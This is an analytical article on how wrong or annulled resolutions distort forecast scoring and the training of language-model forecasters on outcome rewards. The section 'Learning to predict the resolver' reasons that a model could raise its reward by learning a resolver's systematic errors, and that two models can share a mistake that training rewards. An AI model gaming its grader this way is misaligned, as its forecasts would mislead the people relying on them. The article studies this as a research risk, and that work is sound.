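The logarithmic score ranks a forecast of 3% above one of 1%, and would do so at any error rate above about 1.8%. The forecaster who says 0.1% is the most accurate of the five but comes last. They lose 6.9 points on each wrong label, and then need about 156 correctly resolved questions to catch up with someone who says 2%.

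Many programs limit this damage by capping forecasts. In their comparison of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues restricted every forecast to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the penalty on any one question could not exceed 6.9. They point out that the cap also reduces the penalty for real overconfidence.

Forecasters can protect themselves in the same way, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show with a simple model. They assume that true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and that a fraction *η* of labels is flipped at random. A forecaster who knows every true probability does better on the logarithmic score by never going below

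*t* = 2*η* / (1 + 2*η*)

or above 1 − *t*. With 2% errors, the best limits are 3.8% and 96.2%. The gain is tiny in their model, from an average penalty of 0.5200 to 0.5192, because only one question in 13 has a probability outside those limits. Converting every *p* into *q* would do slightly better, at 0.5186. In a set made up mostly of long shots, the gain would be much larger.

Wrong labels also make it harder to settle a ranking by trying several scores. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) explains that a perfect forecaster beats any rival on every strictly proper score, but that these scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. When labels contain errors, someone who forecasts events perfectly is an imperfect forecaster of labels. Suppose events have a 1% chance of happening, and one person says 1% while another says 6%. If 2% of labels are wrong, the first person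 does better on the Brier score but worse on the logarithmic score.

The Brier score is less sensitive to wrong labels on long shots, but that is partly because it gives long shots little weight. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses on the coin flips averages about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips averages about 0.1, which is the better score. If rare disasters matter to a site, choosing the Brier score isn't enough to deal with its label errors.

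Weather forecasters have the same trouble, because the people who report tornadoes and aircraft icing make mistakes. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, warns that proper scores can favor worse forecasts of the truth, and that changes in observation quality can hide real changes in skill. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) adds that forecasts scored against data with different amounts of noise may be ranked in the wrong order. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099 when all resolutions are right and 0.0291 when 2% are wrong. Moving from a site with no errors to one with a 2% error rate would therefore nearly triple the forecaster's score on such questions without any loss of skill.

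### Noise compared with luck

For events with mid-range probabilities, chance adds far more variance to the recorded outcome than wrong resolutions do. If an event has a 30% probability, chance alone gives the recorded outcome a variance of 0.21, and a 2% rate of wrong resolutions raises that by only 1.5%. For an event with a 1% probability, the same error rate nearly triples the variance.

Over more questions, luck and the extra variance average out, but the shift from *p* to *q* does not. The shift becomes as large as the standard error of the observed Yes rate after about 75 questions for 1% events and about 3,300 for 30% events. A forecaster with a disappointing score on a few hundred questions can therefore reasonably blame luck if the probabilities were in the middle of the scale, but should check the resolutions first if the events were long shots.

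### What annulments leave behind

Annulling only non-events inflates the share of Yes labels, as in the earlier example of events with a 10% chance. The odds of a Yes among the scored questions equal the true odds multiplied by the share of events kept and divided by the share of non-events kept. For events with a 30% chance, the true odds are 3 to 7. Keeping every event but only half of the non-events doubles the odds to 6 to 7, so about 46% of the remaining labels are Yes.

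Statisticians treat this as a problem of missing data. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) sets out their standard categories, which fit annulments well:

- Missing completely at random: the chance of annulment has nothing to do with the question or its answer. Expected scores stay the same, and losing 8% of the questions widens standard errors by only about 4%.
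- Missing at random: the chance depends on something visible, such as the subject. If a site annuls more questions about war than about sport, its averages lean towards sport, but comparing forecasters within each subject removes the bias.
- Not missing at random: the chance depends on the missing answer itself, as when a No is hard to prove. An analyst then has to model how the annulments came about, because ignoring them generally biases the results.

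Even without knowing which category applies, an analyst can put bounds on the bias. Bosse and colleagues report that about 30% of binary questions on Metaculus resolve Yes and that the site has historically annulled about 8%. Assuming the 30% refers only to questions that received an answer, the true Yes rate was between 27.6%, if every annulled question was really a No, and 35.6%, if every one was really a Yes. Annulments therefore can't have distorted the site's overall Yes rate by more than about six points, although the distortion could be far larger in a subject where annulments are common. Some annulled questions have no true answer because they rested on a false assumption.

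Answers can also be missing because the questions are still open. A question on whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve Yes in 2024, but it usually can't resolve No until 2030. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Whenever the simulation collected the data before the last deadline, this forecaster's probabilities looked too low.

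Lehmann then looked for this effect in 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 questions that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of the questions had a scheduled resolution date after that, but including them raised the observed frequency of Yes, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. That is a larger shift than errors of 2% in each direction cause for an event with a 30% chance. A simple remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if its answer is known, though this discards valid resolutions. Metaculus adjusts for the effect in its public track record.

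Research datasets don't always do so. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues. A model with access to the date when the researchers collected the questions can infer that the answer to these questions must be Yes.

People can create the same bias by choosing which forecasts to look at. *Beyond the record* (2026) shows that if an analyst selects only the most extreme weather that occurred, forecasts appear to underpredict it, even when nothing is wrong with them. Someone makes the same mistake if they look only at the wars on a site that did break out and complain that forecasters gave most of them less than a 50% chance.

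### Real errors come in clusters

So far we have assumed that errors are equally likely on all questions. Real resolvers make most of their mistakes on certain kinds of questions, which can be much worse than the same number of errors spread evenly.

Suppose a tenth of a site's questions are about obscure official decisions, each with a 50% chance of happening. The resolver misses 40% of the decisions that do happen and makes no other mistakes. Then 20% of the labels on these questions are wrong, but only 2% of labels across the whole site. Because every error turns a Yes into a No, the probability of a Yes label on these questions falls to 30%. An expert who correctly forecasts 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on them, while someone who forecasts 30% gets a better score of 0.21. If the errors were spread evenly across the site and in both directions, 50% would still be the best forecast.

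Averaged over the whole site, that is a loss of 0.004 per question for the expert. In the tests by Bosse and colleagues, the gap between GPT-5 and its smaller version, GPT-5 Mini, was only 0.006. A small error rate can therefore affect which of two good forecasters scores higher.

The example is plausible because the FutureSearch agents could resolve a question No when a search found nothing, so many of their errors on obscure official matters are probably false Nos. Bosse and colleagues found that such agents also struggle with search forms, pages that load data only after a click, and long PDF documents.

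Errors are also more common near thresholds. One of the FutureSearch questions was whether coal's share of US electricity generation in October 2025 would be at least 16.00%. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it will be, and a further 5% chance that it will be between 15.95% and 16.00%. A resolver who relies on a news article that rounds to one decimal place will record Yes in both cases, so the best-scoring forecast is 45%. This error most hurts a forecaster who has worked out that the figure will be 15.97% and confidently says No.

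The choice of resolver matters too. Another question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any new road-safety grants on its website in a given period. Agents built on Gemini 3 Pro saw that the page had been updated in that period and resolved the question without checking further. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 either recognized that the current page couldn't settle the question or found archived copies from the right dates. A site that changes its resolver can therefore suddenly change everyone's scores on such questions.

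Biased labels can also make a forecaster look biased. On the FutureSearch questions, each model's average forecast was between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved Yes. Either the models leaned towards Yes or the resolver missed many events. Missed events could fully explain even the smallest gap only if the resolver had missed about a fifth of the events that happened. The human audit found only one such miss in 100 questions, and one error in the opposite direction, so most of the gap probably came from the models leaning towards Yes.

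Clusters also make scores less predictable. Among 1,000 questions with an error rate of 2%, independent mistakes would usually produce between 11 and 29 wrong labels. If the questions come in families of ten that depend on the same reading of the rules, and the resolver gets each family entirely right or entirely wrong, the usual range is from 0 to about 48. Polymarket's series of markets on Strategy's bitcoin sales shows how one decision about evidence can affect several related questions. A tournament may therefore contain far fewer independent tests of its resolver than questions.

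### Correcting the scores

If the error rates are known, a scorer can undo their average effect. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapt a method from machine learning. Let *S*(Yes) and *S*(No) be the ordinary scores that a forecast would get for each answer. The corrected score is

[(1 − *r*₀)*S*(Yes) − *r*₁*S*(No)] / (1 − *r*₀ − *r*₁) if the label is Yes, and

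[(1 − *r*₁)*S*(No) − *r*₀*S*(Yes)] / (1 − *r*₀ − *r*₁) if the label is No.

In the set where none of the events happen, a 1% forecast now scores −0.0203 for each No label and 1.0005 for each Yes label. With 2% of the labels wrong, its average score is 0.0001, the same as it would get with correct labels. A 3% forecast averages 0.0009, so the 1% forecast again scores better, as it should.

The correction works only on average, and the gap between these two forecasts doesn't reach twice its standard error until there are more than 200 questions. With correct labels, the 1% forecast would score better on every question. The correction also becomes more erratic as wrong labels become more common, because its denominator shrinks.

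A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the error rates exactly. If the scorer assumes 2% but the resolver turns 4% of true Noes into Yeses, the 1% and 3% forecasts are almost tied again. If the labels are perfect, the correction overshoots, and the best report for an event with a 3% chance is about 1%. The FutureSearch audit of 100 questions could not distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 9%, so a correction based on an audit of that size could easily do harm. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment*, which deals with tornado and icing reports, estimates the rates from trusted observations or expert opinion.

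Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, suggest another correction, which averages the score over what might really have happened, given the observation. If an event with a 1% chance is labelled Yes, the chance that it really happened is 33%, so the forecast gets 33% of its score for Yes plus 67% of its score for No. They prove that this score has the same average as Ferro's and never a larger variance. In this example, its standard deviation is about two-thirds lower than with Liu and Chen's formula. But the calculation requires the event's true probability, which is what forecasters are trying to estimate, so the method suits rainfall, which has long records, better than one-off political events.

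All of these corrections also work poorly when errors are clustered. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the same noise formula for programs that grade mathematical answers. They acknowledge that a correction based on average error rates leaves some bias when the rates vary from case to case. On the site with the obscure official decisions, a correction for a 2% error rate would barely help the expert who forecasts 50%.

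Liu and Chen also show how to estimate error rates without any trusted labels, by measuring how often people agree. Suppose a share *π* of the true answers is Yes and several people judge each question, making mistakes independently and at the same rates. The chance that one, two or three of them all say Yes is

*π*(1 − *r*₁)^*k* + (1 − *π*)*r*₀^*k*, for *k* = 1, 2 and 3.

These three equations are enough to find *π*, *r*₀ and *r*₁ if we also know whether Yes or No is the more common true answer. Without knowing this, we couldn't tell a group that always answers correctly from one that always answers incorrectly. The method then uses the corrected formula to score each person against the answer of another participant chosen at random. In tests on data from a forecasting competition, these scores were close to the participants' real Brier scores.

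*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a simpler substitute for the true outcome, which is the crowd's average forecast moved closer to 0% or 100%. In principle, a site could score annulled questions against this adjusted forecast. But doing so would penalize forecasters who had good reasons to disagree with the crowd, and it would not help if most of the crowd had misread the question.

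Agreement between people, or programs, is only informative if they don't tend to make the same mistakes. In the FutureSearch project, two copies of the same Gemini agent with identical instructions disagreed on 70 of the 1,499 questions. If their mistakes were independent, each would be wrong about 2.4% of the time. A third copy with different instructions disagreed with each of them on 100 to 102 questions, so some of the agreement between the first two probably came from their shared instructions. The Gemini agents also got the question about Venezuela-related sanctions wrong together, and counting disagreements cannot reveal a shared mistake.

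## How much does this noise matter when resolutions are training rewards?

Language models have become better forecasters by training on thousands of resolutions, some of which were surely wrong. Random errors in a few percent of resolutions probably do little harm, because chance already adds much more noise to the rewards. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a model can learn the pattern.

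### Gains from imperfect labels

In their 2025 study of outcome-based training, Turtel and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 10,000 resolved Yes/No questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open, gave the model news headlines from before that date, and rewarded its forecast with the negative Brier score. The model saw the questions in chronological order and only once each, because repeated passes taught it what had happened instead of how to forecast.

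They then added 100,000 questions that a program had written and answered without human involvement. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the original model had a Brier score of 0.215. The trained model scored 0.190 when they combined seven of its forecasts for each question. OpenAI's o1, probably a much larger model, scored 0.202, and Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151.

About ten in eleven of the training labels therefore came from a program. The model improved despite any mistakes in those labels, but the extra questions may not explain much of the improvement. Training on the 10,000 Polymarket questions alone had already brought the score to 0.199, and combining seven forecasts probably helped too.

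AlphaBet, which Ye and colleagues released in October 2026, also trains the model, GLM-4.5-Air, to find its own evidence. The model searches an archive of news published before the forecast date, reads articles, runs calculations and gives probabilities. The labels are Polymarket resolutions, and the reward is again the negative Brier score, with penalties for badly formatted answers. On 230 later events from the Forecast-Dojo collection, training improved the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of correct top choices from 41.6% to 50.5%.

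These Brier scores aren't directly comparable with the much lower ones of Turtel's model, because Ye and colleagues sum the squared errors over all of a question's options, which makes the worst possible score 2 instead of 1. On this scale, giving every option the same probability scored 0.771, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, scored 0.624 at its high-effort setting.

To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same articles, and the trained model scored about 0.06 better. Swapping the original model's articles for those found by the trained model improved a reader's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, the skill that wrong labels would distort most directly. With no articles, the trained model still scored 0.035 better, so it had probably also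 learned general habits, such as how confident to be.

### Training on coin flips

Levy's experiment with grade-school mathematics shows the effect of chance without any wrong labels. It compared models trained on the true answers, on random draws of 0 or 100, and on formatting alone.

The results of training on random draws depended heavily on the particular draws. In two runs that differed only in the draws, one model ended up close to the version trained on true answers and the other close to the format-only version. Over several runs of 512 examples each, models trained this way averaged about 65% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points.

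The 75% from training on true answers is four standard deviations above the result from training on random outcomes, and the 67.5% from rewarding only the format is one above it. This is strong evidence that a model learns much faster from true probabilities than from random outcomes, but weak evidence that random outcomes are worse than no feedback.

Levy also trained models on real resolutions from Manifold and Metaculus, and let them read Wikipedia articles as they stood before the forecast date. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy attributed this to outcomes being too noisy for efficient training at this scale. That can't be the whole explanation, because Turtel's model, which had 14 billion parameters like the largest model in this experiment, did learn from real outcomes.

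Another possible reason is the normalizing step in standard GRPO, which Levy's note of October 2026 blames for weakening the outcome-based results.

### The flaw in standard GRPO

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps updates from different questions similar in size, which helps stabilize training. But when outcomes are uncertain, it also changes which forecast earns the best reward.

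Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, and the model answers 10%, 20% and 30%. The table shows how far each answer's Brier reward is above or below the group's average, before and after the division. The average columns weight Yes by 20% and No by 80%.

| Answer | If Yes | If No | Average | If Yes, divided | If No, divided | Average, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.163 | +0.037 | −0.003 | −1.25 | +1.11 | +0.64 |
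| 20% | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.17 |
| 30% | +0.157 | −0.043 | −0.003 | +1.20 | −1.31 | −0.81 |

Without the division, the honest answer of 20% does best on average. With it, 10% does best, so training pushes the forecasts down.

Without the division, the rewards are about four times as spread out after a Yes as after a No, so one Yes balances four Noes and keeps the forecast at 20%. The division removes this difference, so a Yes pushes the forecast up only about as hard as a No pushes it down. The forecast then drifts towards 0% or 100%, depending on which answer is more common.

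Ye and colleagues prove a general version for questions with any number of options. Let *q* be the true probability of an outcome, and *σ* the standard deviation of the rewards the model's answers would get if that outcome happened. For large groups, the division pushes forecasts toward probabilities proportional to *q*/*σ*. In the example, *q*/*σ* is 0.2/0.131 for Yes and 0.8/0.033 for No, so the target for Yes is about 6% instead of 20%. As the forecasts fall, the standard deviations become even more unequal and the target falls further. With more than two options, the division can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one option to another.

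In practice it has mostly produced overconfidence. In Turtel and colleagues' tests, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with standard GRPO, compared with 7.9% without the division. For example, the model trained with the division gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron.

Ye and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with and without the division. The division made both the Brier and logarithmic scores worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was correct, so the problem would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

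The flaw also makes Levy's simulation harder to interpret. Suppose the answer to a problem is 60. When the target is 60, answers closer to 60 still earn more after the division. When the target is instead a random draw, with a 60% chance of being 100 and otherwise 0, the division pushes the model away from 60 and towards 100. The gap between 75% and 65% accuracy therefore reflects both chance and the flaw, and only a rerun could separate their effects. The flaw less readily explains the models that answered 50% to everything, because it normally pushes forecasts away from the middle.

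### Market prices as targets

Levy also tried to avoid the randomness of outcomes by using market prices as targets. The training set contained the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume, each with a short news summary written by another language model. The reward increased as the forecast got closer to the current price, as measured by cross-entropy.

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from −1.66 to −0.42 on this measure, where higher is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62 on the same questions. This shows that a small model can learn to imitate a market, but not that it predicts events better than Sonnet, because Levy never compared these forecasts with outcomes.

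One of the failures shows the kind of labeling error that market prices can guard against. The market was on whether Israel and Iran would break their ceasefire by July 11, 2025, and its rules excluded intercepted missiles. The news summary reported that missiles were launched on the day the ceasefire began and that some were intercepted, and it concluded that the market must have resolved Yes. The trained model put the probability at 100%, while the market price implied 0.6%. If the model that wrote the summary had resolved the question, the training label would have been Yes.

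Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue that whether market prices or outcomes make the better training target depends on how many similar events there are. With few events, prices are the better guide to the true probability. With many, outcomes may become the better guide because their randomness averages out, while errors in the prices may persist. For example, if events have a 30% chance of happening and their prices are always five points too high, outcomes become the better guide after about 84 similar events.

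A model trained only on prices would also struggle to beat the market. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest using prices and outcomes together. They describe a compromise by Halawi and colleagues, who counted a forecast as correct if it was up to 15 percentage points closer to the outcome than the market price was. If the price was 60% and the outcome was Yes, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted as correct. A wrong resolution can then pull the model's forecast no more than 15 points away from the market price.

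But training on prices doesn't keep a model from learning a resolver's habits, because traders bet on the resolution. In the market on Strategy's May bitcoin sale, the price of Yes collapsed as soon as Polymarket posted its note, so a model trained to match that price would have learned the same thing as one trained on the No label.

### Do wrong labels spoil reasoning?

Researchers have tested wrong labels more directly in mathematics and other subjects where they know the right answers. In these experiments, the model usually gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. Three studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about how many labels can be wrong without much harm to training.

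The most pessimistic paper is Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). Earlier researchers had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong labels did almost as well as one trained on correct labels. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those labels and found that eight were actually correct. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and in others the checking software had failed to recognize the right answer in a different format. They removed about 16% of the dataset in a fuller check, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

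They then trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different shares of wrong labels. Accuracy fell steadily, by about 1.5% with 10% wrong labels and by nearly 10% when every label was wrong. They found no safe level of noise. A model trained only on wrong labels did no better than one rewarded just for formatting. When half the labels were wrong, several newer training algorithms failed to make up for the damage. One of these was Cai and colleagues' correction, which failed even when given the true error rates.

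Zhu and Kang's other experiment used real human mistakes in a popular training set for turning plain English questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples and had to correct 372. Models trained on the original version were about 6% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one.

By contrast, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, report that models can often learn despite many wrong labels. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, and created wrong labels by replacing the correct answer with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong labels, most results stayed close to those with clean labels. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong labels, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got noticeably worse when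 50% or more were wrong.

Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as harm. Zhu and Kang stress that a loss of 1.5% at 10% noise is measurable, but someone else might describe it as close to the result with clean labels. Both studies used mistakes the model itself tends to make, and both tested Qwen models specialized in mathematics, so neither the type of wrong label nor the choice of model explains the disagreement.

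The choice of problems could matter too. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts. For their Qwen models in mathematics and science, training on just eight such problems worked almost as well as training on 2,048. If 30% of the 2,048 labels are wrong, more than 1,400 are still correct, far more than these models seem to need. The models were probably getting better at using what they had learned in earlier training, and a few correct labels were enough for that.

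Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, separate wrong labels the model can produce as answers from those it can't. If the model never produces the label, every attempt earns zero, so no attempt is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the label is a mistake the model sometimes makes, training rewards and reinforces that mistake.

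They used 800 mathematics problems to test both kinds on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives the average accuracy on mathematics tests and on tests in other subjects. Before training, the model scored 24.8% on the mathematics tests and 27.7% on the others.

| Wrong labels | Mathematics, model can't produce them | Mathematics, model can produce them | Other subjects, model can't produce them | Other subjects, model can produce them |
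|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

Wrong answers that the model can produce do more harm at every noise level, and at 90% noise they leave the model worse than before training. The pattern in mathematics is odd, however, because the gap is six points at 10% noise but less than two from 30% to 70%. Chance probably affected some of these results. In the other subjects, the gap mostly grows with the share of wrong labels, which fits the explanation better.

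Yang and colleagues also found that, with half the labels wrong, the model at first improved on the wrongly labeled problems about as quickly as on the others, because what it learned from correct labels carried over. It fell behind on the wrongly labeled problems only later in training. The same share of wrong labels could therefore look harmless after a short training run and harmful after a longer one.

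### What carries over to Yes/No questions

A model can always produce the wrong answer to a Yes/No question. It doesn't need to make one particular mistake, because every forecast earns some reward and higher forecasts earn more when the label is Yes. A wrong label therefore reverses the ranking of all the model's answers, and training reinforces the worst of them. By Yang's distinction, every wrong resolution is the more harmful kind.

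But error rates in resolutions are much lower than in most of these experiments. The FutureSearch audit found errors in about 4% of resolutions. If the 1.5% loss that Zhu and Kang measured at 10% noise shrinks in proportion, the loss at a 4% error rate would be about 0.6%.

Even when every forecasting label is correct, some outcomes will be surprising, since an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five. A false Yes looks the same as one of these unlikely events, and the model already has to learn from the average of many labels. In mathematics, by contrast, a correct answer should always earn the reward, so a wrong label conflicts with what the model learns from the other labels.

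Errors scattered at random do limited lasting damage. If 2% of labels are wrong in each direction, the best forecast moves by at most two percentage points, which adds no more than 0.0004 to the Brier score against the true outcomes. With 5% errors, the limit is 0.0025. Training improved the Brier score of Turtel's model by 0.025, ten times the larger limit. An increase of 0.0004 would be undetectable in the model's test, where the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score ran from 0.178 to 0.203.

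Unlikely events are again the exception. When the model's forecasts are around 2%, a Yes label pushes them up 49 times as hard as a No label pushes them down. This is correct if the labels are right, since it lets one real event balance 49 non-events. But one false Yes then cancels the effect of 49 correct Noes. A model trained mainly on unlikely events would learn not to forecast much below the rate of false Yeses, however strong the evidence that nothing will happen.

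Reusing a label means that one mistake affects more rewards, though the error rate stays the same. AlphaBet's training produces 16 answers for every forecasting task, and each event supplies about four tasks, so one wrong resolution sets the rewards for around 60 answers. If 2% of its 1,028 training events had wrong labels, about 20 events would produce wrong rewards in this way.

Passing through the data only once, as Turtel and colleagues did, probably helps, because a model trained on the same question many times can memorize its wrong label. In a single pass, the model can learn only what the question has in common with others, so this protection doesn't work when many questions have the same kind of error.

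### Learning to predict the resolver

A model can't predict from a question's wording whether a random mistake will affect the resolution, so the best it can do is make all its forecasts slightly less extreme. But if the resolver makes more mistakes on certain kinds of questions, the model can earn higher rewards by predicting those mistakes.

With the resolver who misses 40% of obscure official decisions, for example, a model gains 0.04 in average reward on those questions by forecasting 30% instead of the true 50%. That is more than the 0.025 that Turtel's model gained on average from all its training. A model can learn to do this without any information about the resolver, just by picking up that questions about agency websites and official registers tend to resolve No.

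A model trained on Polymarket could similarly learn the conventions of UMA's voters. From cases like Strategy's bitcoin sale, it might learn that evidence published after the deadline doesn't count. That would help a trader, who is paid according to the resolution. Turtel and colleagues estimated that their model would have earned $52 by betting on one share in each test question, and knowing how Polymarket resolves its markets would be a legitimate way to earn such a profit. But the same knowledge would make the model's forecasts misleading to someone who wants to know whether Strategy will sell bitcoin.

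The usual tests wouldn't reveal the problem. Turtel and colleagues trained and tested their model on Polymarket questions, so a model that had learned how the site's questions tend to be resolved would score better. AlphaBet also improved on a separate benchmark, FutureX, where its Brier score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. This makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the quirks of one site, but only to the extent that the people or programs behind FutureX resolved its questions differently.

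Rising rewards during training also don't show that the labels are sound. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model's average reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with clean ones, because the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give. They call this a confirmation bias loop. When Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama model on mathematics, its reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong labels, because the model memorized them.

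Something similar could happen when one language model resolves the questions used to train another. Suppose both assume that an agency announces all its decisions in press releases, when it records most of them only in a database. The forecaster gives low probabilities, the resolver finds no press release and answers No, and training rewards the forecaster for a false assumption. Hiding the forecasts from the resolver doesn't prevent this, because the two models can share a mistake without communicating.

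For now, this danger is inferred from how the rewards work, not from experiments. Turtel and colleagues, Levy, and Ye and colleagues did not deliberately vary the share of wrong resolutions in their forecasting data, and the three studies that did vary wrong labels used other kinds of tasks. A direct test would train the same model several times on the same questions, with 0%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the labels flipped at random. It would then flip the same numbers of labels in a pattern, for example by changing Yes to No only on questions about obscure official decisions.

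Flipping labels is easy, but the researchers would need a test set whose answers people had carefully checked. Otherwise, they would be grading the models against answers with the same errors. At the FutureSearch expert's pace, checking a test set as large as Turtel and colleagues' 1,265 questions would take about 275 hours.

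## What should a training set do with doubtful resolutions?

A good default is to drop annulled questions, have a person resolve disputed ones again, and keep the other labels unchanged unless someone has measured how often they are wrong. Lower weights, fractional labels, market prices and corrected rewards each suit narrower cases.

The choice also depends on whether the model should predict rulings, as a trader's model should, or events in the world. Rulings rarely differ from what happened, but when they do, the question is often disputed.

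### Dropping questions

Many datasets drop annulled questions as a side effect of how they assign labels. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) uses past Polymarket markets only if they resolved Yes or No. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the label from the final price. A Yes/No market counts as Yes if the Yes price ended at 99 cents or more and as No if it ended at 1 cent or less, so a market that paid 50-50 is excluded. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) also uses a price threshold and keeps only questions with at least one confident label.

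These rules remove markets that resolved 50-50 but not disputed markets that ended in Yes or No, because those have the same final prices as undisputed ones. Forecast-Dojo may contain a larger share of disputed markets than Polymarket as a whole, because it requires steady trading and heavily traded markets attract more disputes. That requirement removed 7,086 of 9,051 candidate training events.

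Another Forecast-Dojo filter removes events where the market was nearly certain of the recorded outcome throughout. If the market was nearly certain of the true outcome but the resolver recorded the wrong one, the result looks like a surprise and the event can stay in. This filter and a related one removed only 188 of 1,965 training events, so they can't have raised the share of wrong labels by more than about a tenth.

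*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats the platform's resolution as the truth. Until a market question resolves, it scores forecasts against the crowd's forecast from the day before. That forecast usually approaches the outcome as the resolution date nears, but a question heading for annulment has no outcome for it to approach. Its published resolution files have a number for the outcome and a flag for whether the question has resolved, but no field for a dispute.

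Dropping doubtful questions is safe if a question's chance of being doubtful doesn't depend on its answer. Otherwise it changes the share of Yes labels. For example, annulling questions only when the event didn't happen raises that share. *CruxBench* (2026) runs this risk by instructing a language model to mark a question unresolvable if the criteria are unclear, the evidence conflicts, or the event or data is "not reported". This is a sensible precaution against false answers, but a lack of reports is often the only evidence for a No, so a model that follows the instructions strictly will discard more questions whose answer is No than Yes.

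Dropping questions for their wording alone is safer. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excludes a Kalshi market on whether a certain Claude model would be the top-ranked AI model on April 30, 2026, because the rule didn't specify whose ranking counted. Anyone could have seen that gap before the ranking came out. However, such checks can remove many questions. For *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, researchers collected more than 500 resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold, and only 242 passed a language model's check for clarity and coherence.

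### OpenForesight's filters

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) filtered far more heavily to build the OpenForesight training set, described in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. Its questions have short written answers, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister. Chandak and colleagues preferred these to Yes/No questions, which a model can get right half the time even if it reasons badly.

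The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote up to three questions for each of 248,321 news articles and took the answers from the articles. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, then checked the questions:

| After this step | Questions left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the questions | 744,963 | 100% |
| Rejecting invalid questions | 295,274 | 40% |
| Choosing the best question per article | 157,260 | 21% |
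| Removing hints that give away the answer | 150,500 | 20% |
| Removing numerical answers | 62,279 | 8% |
| Removing questions that resolved before 2024 | 52,183 | 7% |

To be valid, a question had to be about the future, and the article had to support a single definite answer. The other 60% were rejected, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the question.

To test the filters, Chandak and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B on three versions of the data. It got worse at forecasting when trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions, and improved when trained on 30,000 questions with only the hints removed. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions gave higher accuracy and a better Brier score in a third of the training steps.

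The hints did the most damage, which isn't surprising, since more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer. The remaining filters also helped much more than the lost data hurt. But the experiment doesn't show how much of their benefit came from removing doubtful labels, because the fully filtered set also had no numerical answers and came from a single outlet, *Forbes*.

Some errors remain. When Chandak and colleagues gave a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the source articles, it answered 95% of the questions correctly. If bad labels caused every miss, about 2,600 labels are bad. This check can't detect errors in the articles themselves.

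The resolution dates are less reliable because news articles sometimes report an event weeks after it happened. Chandak and colleagues used the article's publication date or the date proposed by the question-writing model, whichever was earlier. They let the forecasting model read news only up to a month before that date. If an article appeared more than a month after the event, the model could still have found the answer in earlier news.

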